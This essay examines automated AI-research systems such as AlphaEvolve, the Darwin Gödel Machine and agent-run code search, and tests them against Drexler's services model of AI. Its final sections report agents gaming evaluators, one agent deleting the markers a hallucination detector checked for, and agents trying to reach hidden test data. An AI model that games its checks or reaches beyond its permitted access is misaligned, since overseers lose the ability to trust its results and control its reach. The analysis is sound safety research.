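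Primer's developers claimed a much larger gain than any in Gundlach and colleagues' list of small changes. They reported that, at 1.9 billion weights, the whole design needed a third of the training compute to match an ordinary Transformer. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, that saving would equal a full year of it. But the figure is the developers' own and covers the complete design, not squared ReLU alone, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. The use of squared ReLU in some open models shows that it is competitive, but does not show that it gives a threefold saving over SwiGLU.

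### What a 1% saving is worth

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a saving of *s* is worth this many days of progress:

$$d = 365\times\frac{-\ln(1-s)}{\ln r}$$

For the 1% saving in Gemini's training, *s* is 0.01.

| Yearly rate of progress | Days of progress in a 1% saving |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times (fixed data and model size) | 7.8 |
| 3 times (2024 estimate) | 3.3 |
| 6 times (2025 estimate) | 2.0 |
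| 16 to 60 times (catch-up) | 1.3 to 0.9 |

The saving is worth about three days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the usual estimate, and about two days if it grows sixfold. This comparison treats time saved on the same chips as equivalent to compute saved. But the estimates count arithmetic operations, so they leave out the gain from a faster kernel that does the same arithmetic, as they do FlashAttention's speedup.

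A few days is too low a value if automated search can keep producing such savings. About 109 independent savings of 1%, or roughly two a week for a year, would cut training time to a third, which equals a year of progress at the 2024 rate. Small steps have added up to a large gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, though people made nearly all of them. The Decoder gives a total speed-up of 33 times from 82 improvements, an average cut in training time of about 4% each.

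Each saving also lasts, because later training runs start from the faster code, and a laboratory can use the freed time for more experiments. But once a better tile-size rule is in use, it becomes the baseline for the next search, which has less inefficiency left to remove. A single discovery moves the curve forward by three days, but making the curve steeper requires a continuing supply of new discoveries.

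### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the whole feedback loop is, including help from general coding assistants as well as dedicated searches. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. In their model, this happens if

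$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to roughly triple each year, which makes this factor 1. The last factor, about 6.5, is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when training efficiency is multiplied by e (about 2.7). The middle factor is how much one extra point adds to research effort. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the middle factor must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

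There is almost no direct evidence about the middle factor, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff more recently reported working about four times as productively with Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is

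$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak at present to sustain an acceleration. They also consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%.

Their conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 6 times a year and research effort still triples, the first factor becomes ln 6/ln 3, or 1.63, and the threshold drops to about 9%, almost equal to the rough estimate. At 10 times a year, the threshold would fall below the estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and research effort may already be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months.

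Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop between AI models and AI research is getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, because the latest models probably add more to research per point than earlier ones. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

They also describe how an acceleration could stall after a "growth spurt", once kernels approach the limits of the chip. Progress would then depend on parts of AI development where improvement is harder to automate. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making trained models run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the historical gain to a change of architecture.

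## Where the systems fit the services account and where they depart from it

Most of the systems described so far pass most of the tests for a service. The table applies the tests to one system of each kind: NASNet for architecture search, VeLO for learned optimizers, AlphaEvolve for evolutionary code search, Meta's KernelEvolve for kernels, and AgenticEvolve (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) for search run by language-model agents that do their own experiments.

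| System | Fixed objective and budget | People set the search space and score | Search does not rewrite itself | People can inspect the result | Result feeds into AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | Yes | Yes | Mostly: the controller learns during the run | The design, but not the trained weights | A little |
| VeLO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but they can test it | Hardly, so far |
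| AlphaEvolve | Yes, for each run | The score; the space only loosely | Mostly: prompts can change during the run | Usually, as code | Yes, through Gemini's training |
| KernelEvolve | Yes, for each kernel | The score; the space only loosely | Yes | Yes, as code | Indirectly |
| AgenticEvolve | Yes | The final score; agents add their own tests | Yes | Yes, as code | Not shown |

Whether a search rewrites itself depends on what counts as rewriting. NASNet's controller and AlphaEvolve's prompts can change during a run, but these changes only steer the current search, and the score and the code that manages the search stay the same. Such learning within a bounded run is much milder than what concerns Drexler, which is open-ended change in a system that ought to be stable. ThetaEvolve is a harder case because it retrains its language model during the search, and someone can keep the retrained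 model after the run ends.

VeLO's weak point is that people can test its update rule but can't read it. Testing covers only the conditions that somebody tries, and good results on small tasks did not reveal VeLO's instability on a much larger model. With Lion, a reader can see from the formula that the step size does not depend on the size of the network.

### From the search space to the evaluator

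In the early searches, people contributed mainly by listing the candidates, such as NASNet's thirteen operations. AlphaEvolve's users supply no such list, so more depends on how they describe the problem and write the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. In 2019, Drexler anticipated this shift in human roles "from technical implementation to general task description and performance evaluation".

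Describing the task has turned out to be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that Google DeepMind's experts spent many months on it, partly rephrasing requests. A mathematician might ask for a new lower bound for the touching-spheres problem in 24 dimensions, but AlphaEvolve did better when the experts turned such a request into a time-limited search that improved the points and the search function together.

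The team built these lessons into an assistant that drafts the whole setup from an ordinary description, and into a checking agent that looks for known loopholes. It then gave the tool to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each. One participant's record shows a series of short runs, with the setup adjusted each time, before any run lasting several days.

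Many of the adjustments concerned the score. One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. A score that counted only hyperplanes could not guide the search, because every set of six scored the same, even one that was close to a solution with five. In discussion with the team, the mathematician arrived at a score that allows some missed edges but penalizes them heavily, so the search can move through incomplete solutions.

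Other adjustments closed loopholes. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Another participant recalled that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The checking agent caught common problems before a run started, but new ones still appeared during the search.

The study has no comparison group, and the team that built the interface also evaluated it. The participants faced no strict limits on computing costs, so they may have run more experiments than most users could afford. The study is still good evidence that people have work to do after the search begins. Drexler expected that guidance from outside the research loop would not slow the loop down. The mathematicians stayed outside each run, but they had to study its results before they knew what to ask for in the next one, so their guidance helped set the pace of work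 on open problems.

People also still influence the search space through the starting program and the form a solution can take. So they now contribute the evaluator as well as choices about the search space, and one of those choices can matter more than the search method, as it did in Gideoni and colleagues' tests.

### Whether development stays separate from the product

AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule is a good test of Drexler's claim that development stays separate from the product, because Gemini models helped write a rule that speeds up Gemini's training. But people tested the rule before Google used it, and AlphaEvolve could benefit only after Google had trained and released a later Gemini model. The case fits Drexler's account well because the running system never altered itself.

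The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, fits it less well. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. The newer system tests each change instead of proving anything. It begins with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. Each round then works as follows:

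1. An outer program picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model reads the agent's records from tasks it failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The agent edits a copy of its own code to add the improvement.
4. The outer program tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final agents had better tools for viewing and editing files, and could produce several solutions and choose among them. The SWE-bench score came from 200 problems, so its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points:

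$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

Picking the best of many agents inflates the score somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points.

This self-improvement was limited. The agents changed only the code around the language model, whose weights stayed fixed, and they could not alter the rules for selecting parents or maintaining the archive. Each edit produced a new agent and left the parent unchanged, so in that respect the system resembles a very fast series of releases, which Drexler's account allows.

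The Darwin Gödel Machine departs from the services account because the same program is both the developer and the product. A change that makes an agent better at programming can also make it better at editing its successor, and no person has to approve a version before it starts building others. Drexler argued that self-modifying agents offer no compelling practical advantage over separate development services. However, when the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers tried a version in which a fixed agent made all the edits, it improved less than the full system. That is evidence against Drexler's argument, though only from small experiments on programming benchmarks.

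### Agents that run their own experiments

In AlphaEvolve and its open-source relative OpenEvolve, a language model usually writes each candidate in one reply and can't test it first. Peng and colleagues instead run three agents in parallel, each keeping a single conversation going for the whole search. An agent edits a program and can write and run up to ten test scripts before submitting it to the evaluator. It can also read programs the other agents have submitted.

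To measure what the experiments add, the researchers compared these agents with otherwise identical ones that could not run test scripts. One task was to pack items of sizes 20 to 100 into bins that hold 150, placing each item as it arrives. The results below show how many more bins the best program used than a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs, and the estimated cost of language-model calls per run.

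| Language model | Agents with experiments | Agents without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

One agent's first submission shows how the experiments helped. The starting program, Best Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated *U*(*L*), the space that a bin with *L* units left would eventually waste, and scored each possible bin for an item of size *s* by the reduction in expected waste:

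$$\text{score} = U(L) - U(L-s)$$

Below 20 units, *U*(*L*) starts out equal to *L*, since nothing more will fit. For larger values of *L*, the estimate was between 7 and 11, and this example uses 9. If an item of size 30 could go into a bin with 45 units left or one with 90, Best Fit picks the first bin and leaves 15 units unusable. The agent's rule scores that bin 9 − 15 = −6 and the emptier one 9 − 9 = 0, so it picks the emptier bin. After tuning on the agent's own sequences, the rule lowered the excess on the hidden tests from 6.55% to 5.39%.

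The agents with experiments also had the best averages on a second task, scheduling jobs in a simulated workshop. The advantage held on new test cases for both tasks. In five of the six combinations of task and model, the agents with experiments matched OpenEvolve's final result within 20 official evaluations, while OpenEvolve had 180 iterations. Without experiments, the agents did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve, so a long conversation and more freedom to choose were not enough to explain the gain.

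Experiments made a run about 2.6 to 13 times as expensive. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the agents without experiments would catch up if they spent the same amount on extra evaluations. They also used only small, fast models, and stronger ones might benefit less from experiments.

Another test used 12 problems in which the system had to recover an equation from data. The agents with experiments recovered the structure of 11 equations, compared with six for those without, and cost about half as much. Each method had only one run per problem, so this result is less certain.

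These agents choose what to investigate, which programs to build on and how to test their ideas. They have more discretion than the services in Drexler's early examples, but their work is still bounded. Each agent could make up to 30 submissions in the packing and scheduling tasks. The limit in the equation problems was 333, but 33 of the 36 agents stopped after 2 to 21 submissions.

### Rival readings

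The writer Gwern Branwen expected this kind of change in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which argues that builders of tools will have strong reasons to turn them into agents. His economic premise is that a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than a system that acts by itself, and will lose to it in competition. His technical premise is that a system learns and performs better if it can choose its own actions, including internal ones such as which data to study, how long to compute and which architecture to use. One of his examples is architecture search with reinforcement learning.

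Architecture search now only weakly supports the technical premise, since random search later came close to matching the trained controllers. AgenticEvolve supports it better, because agents did better when they could run experiments and the rest of the search stayed the same. But the premise uses "agent" in a broad sense that includes a program that chooses its next experiment but has no goal beyond the current task.

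The step from there to an agent with open-ended goals depends on the economic premise. Drexler agrees that people can leave the fast inner loop, but he sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions too. The deployment records so far fit his view, since even YouTube's agents worked from engineers' initial ideas. But these are early systems, and companies might hand over more decisions as the agents improve.

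In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, observes that in the history of machine learning, hand-designed parts tend to give way to learned ones as computing power grows. He concludes that the fastest way to general AI may be an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns architectures and learning rules and generates training environments. On the alternative, which he calls the manual path, people find the necessary parts and then work out how to combine them.

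Drexler and Clune could both count NASNet and VeLO as progress, but they differ over whether such methods remain separate services or merge into one process. DiscoRL fits part of Clune's picture, because its update rule improved when the developers added more varied environments. But people chose the environments, and none of the systems in the table searches over architectures, learning rules and environments together. People also designed the Transformer and found most of the other main changes behind current language models, which is so far an important exception to Clune's historical premise.

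Foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, raise a different objection. Drexler's examples suggested a separate system for each task, which is wasteful if the tasks share most of what a system has to learn. Suppose a separate system costs 100 units per task, while a general model costs 1,000 units once and 1 unit to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the general model is cheaper if

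$$1{,}000 + n < 100n$$

which is true from 11 tasks onward. Automation might then arrive for many tasks at once, and a few companies would supply the model behind most services. A flaw in that model could affect all of them.

NASNet's controller could only design network cells, but later code searches use general models such as Gemini to write kernels, scheduling rules and mathematical constructions. The prompts, tools and evaluators around the model now specialize each system for its task.

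In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 online discussion (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), one participant argues that AI is moving toward a single unified entity, noting that copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, shared the same memories and largely the same values, and that the model had no separate modules of the kind Drexler described. Another replies that GPT-4 was still a bounded service because its copies did not work together toward long-term goals. The two are partly talking about different things. Identical copies can share a weakness without having a common plan, and a common plan would depart much further from Drexler's account.

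Another participant in the discussion proposes engineering limits to keep general models in bounded roles. The system would split work into small tasks, erase the model's input after each one, leave control to code written by people, and have models from different developers check each other. AlphaEvolve's separate model calls come close to meeting some of these limits. AgenticEvolve keeps control in the outer program but does not follow the erasure rule, since each agent carries forward a summary of its findings even when its conversation gets too long.

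In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, and that language models, a single general technology, now provided many of them. But he argued that general capabilities can support focused roles, because prompts and further training make it easy to adapt a general model to a narrow task. He also conceded that general agents looked more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

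This reply preserves the part of Drexler's account about roles but weakens the part about safety. In 2019, he argued that an efficient translation system could not plan a vehicle's route, because optimization would remove abilities it didn't need. A general model that translates may well be able to plan routes too. It stays on task because of its instructions and the limits placed on it, and changing those is easier than adding a missing ability. In his later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he argues that the generality of any single tool makes no difference, since coordinating tools is itself a task. That is true of the speed at which AI research could improve, but a tool's generality still affects what it could do outside its task.

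### Whether optimization sharpens task focus

Drexler wrote that well-optimized components of an AI development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". On this view, stronger optimization leaves fewer resources for anything outside the task. Evaluator exploitation is consistent with that claim if the "task" means getting a high score. For example, a kernel that returns a stored answer can score well without doing the calculation its users wanted.

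If the task means what the users wanted, stronger optimization can make the focus worse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw and outscores every honest candidate. If the candidates are independent, the chance that an exploit wins a search of *n* candidates is

$$P = 1-(1-0.001)^n$$

This is about 1% for 10 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. In a search that learns from its successes, exploits could take over sooner, because one exploit can have many descendants.

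Drexler's condition that the score should penalize side effects helps only with effects that somebody has thought to measure, and only if the system can't tamper with the measurement. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the developers scored agents on whether they stopped falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions not to. It could do this because it was able to edit its own code, which was also useful for the main task.

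Drexler also proposed limiting what a system can do by controlling the information that reaches it, since a system cannot do a task without the information the task requires. This principle is sound, but it depends on actually keeping the information from the system. In an early run without experiments, one of AgenticEvolve's candidate programs used a file path from an error message to find data it was not supposed to have. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages. In the final runs, agents still tried to reach hidden data through their test scripts and candidate programs, but an audit found no successful attempt.

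Evaluator exploitation therefore does not contradict Drexler's narrower claim, since none of these searches pursued a goal unrelated to its score. It does weaken the inference from a narrow focus to safe behavior. Looking for hidden files is wasted effort when they cannot help with the task, but it becomes part of the task when they can raise the score. The access rules in AgenticEvolve depended on compliance and later audits, and Peng and colleagues say that enforcing them would require a sandbox at the operating-system level.
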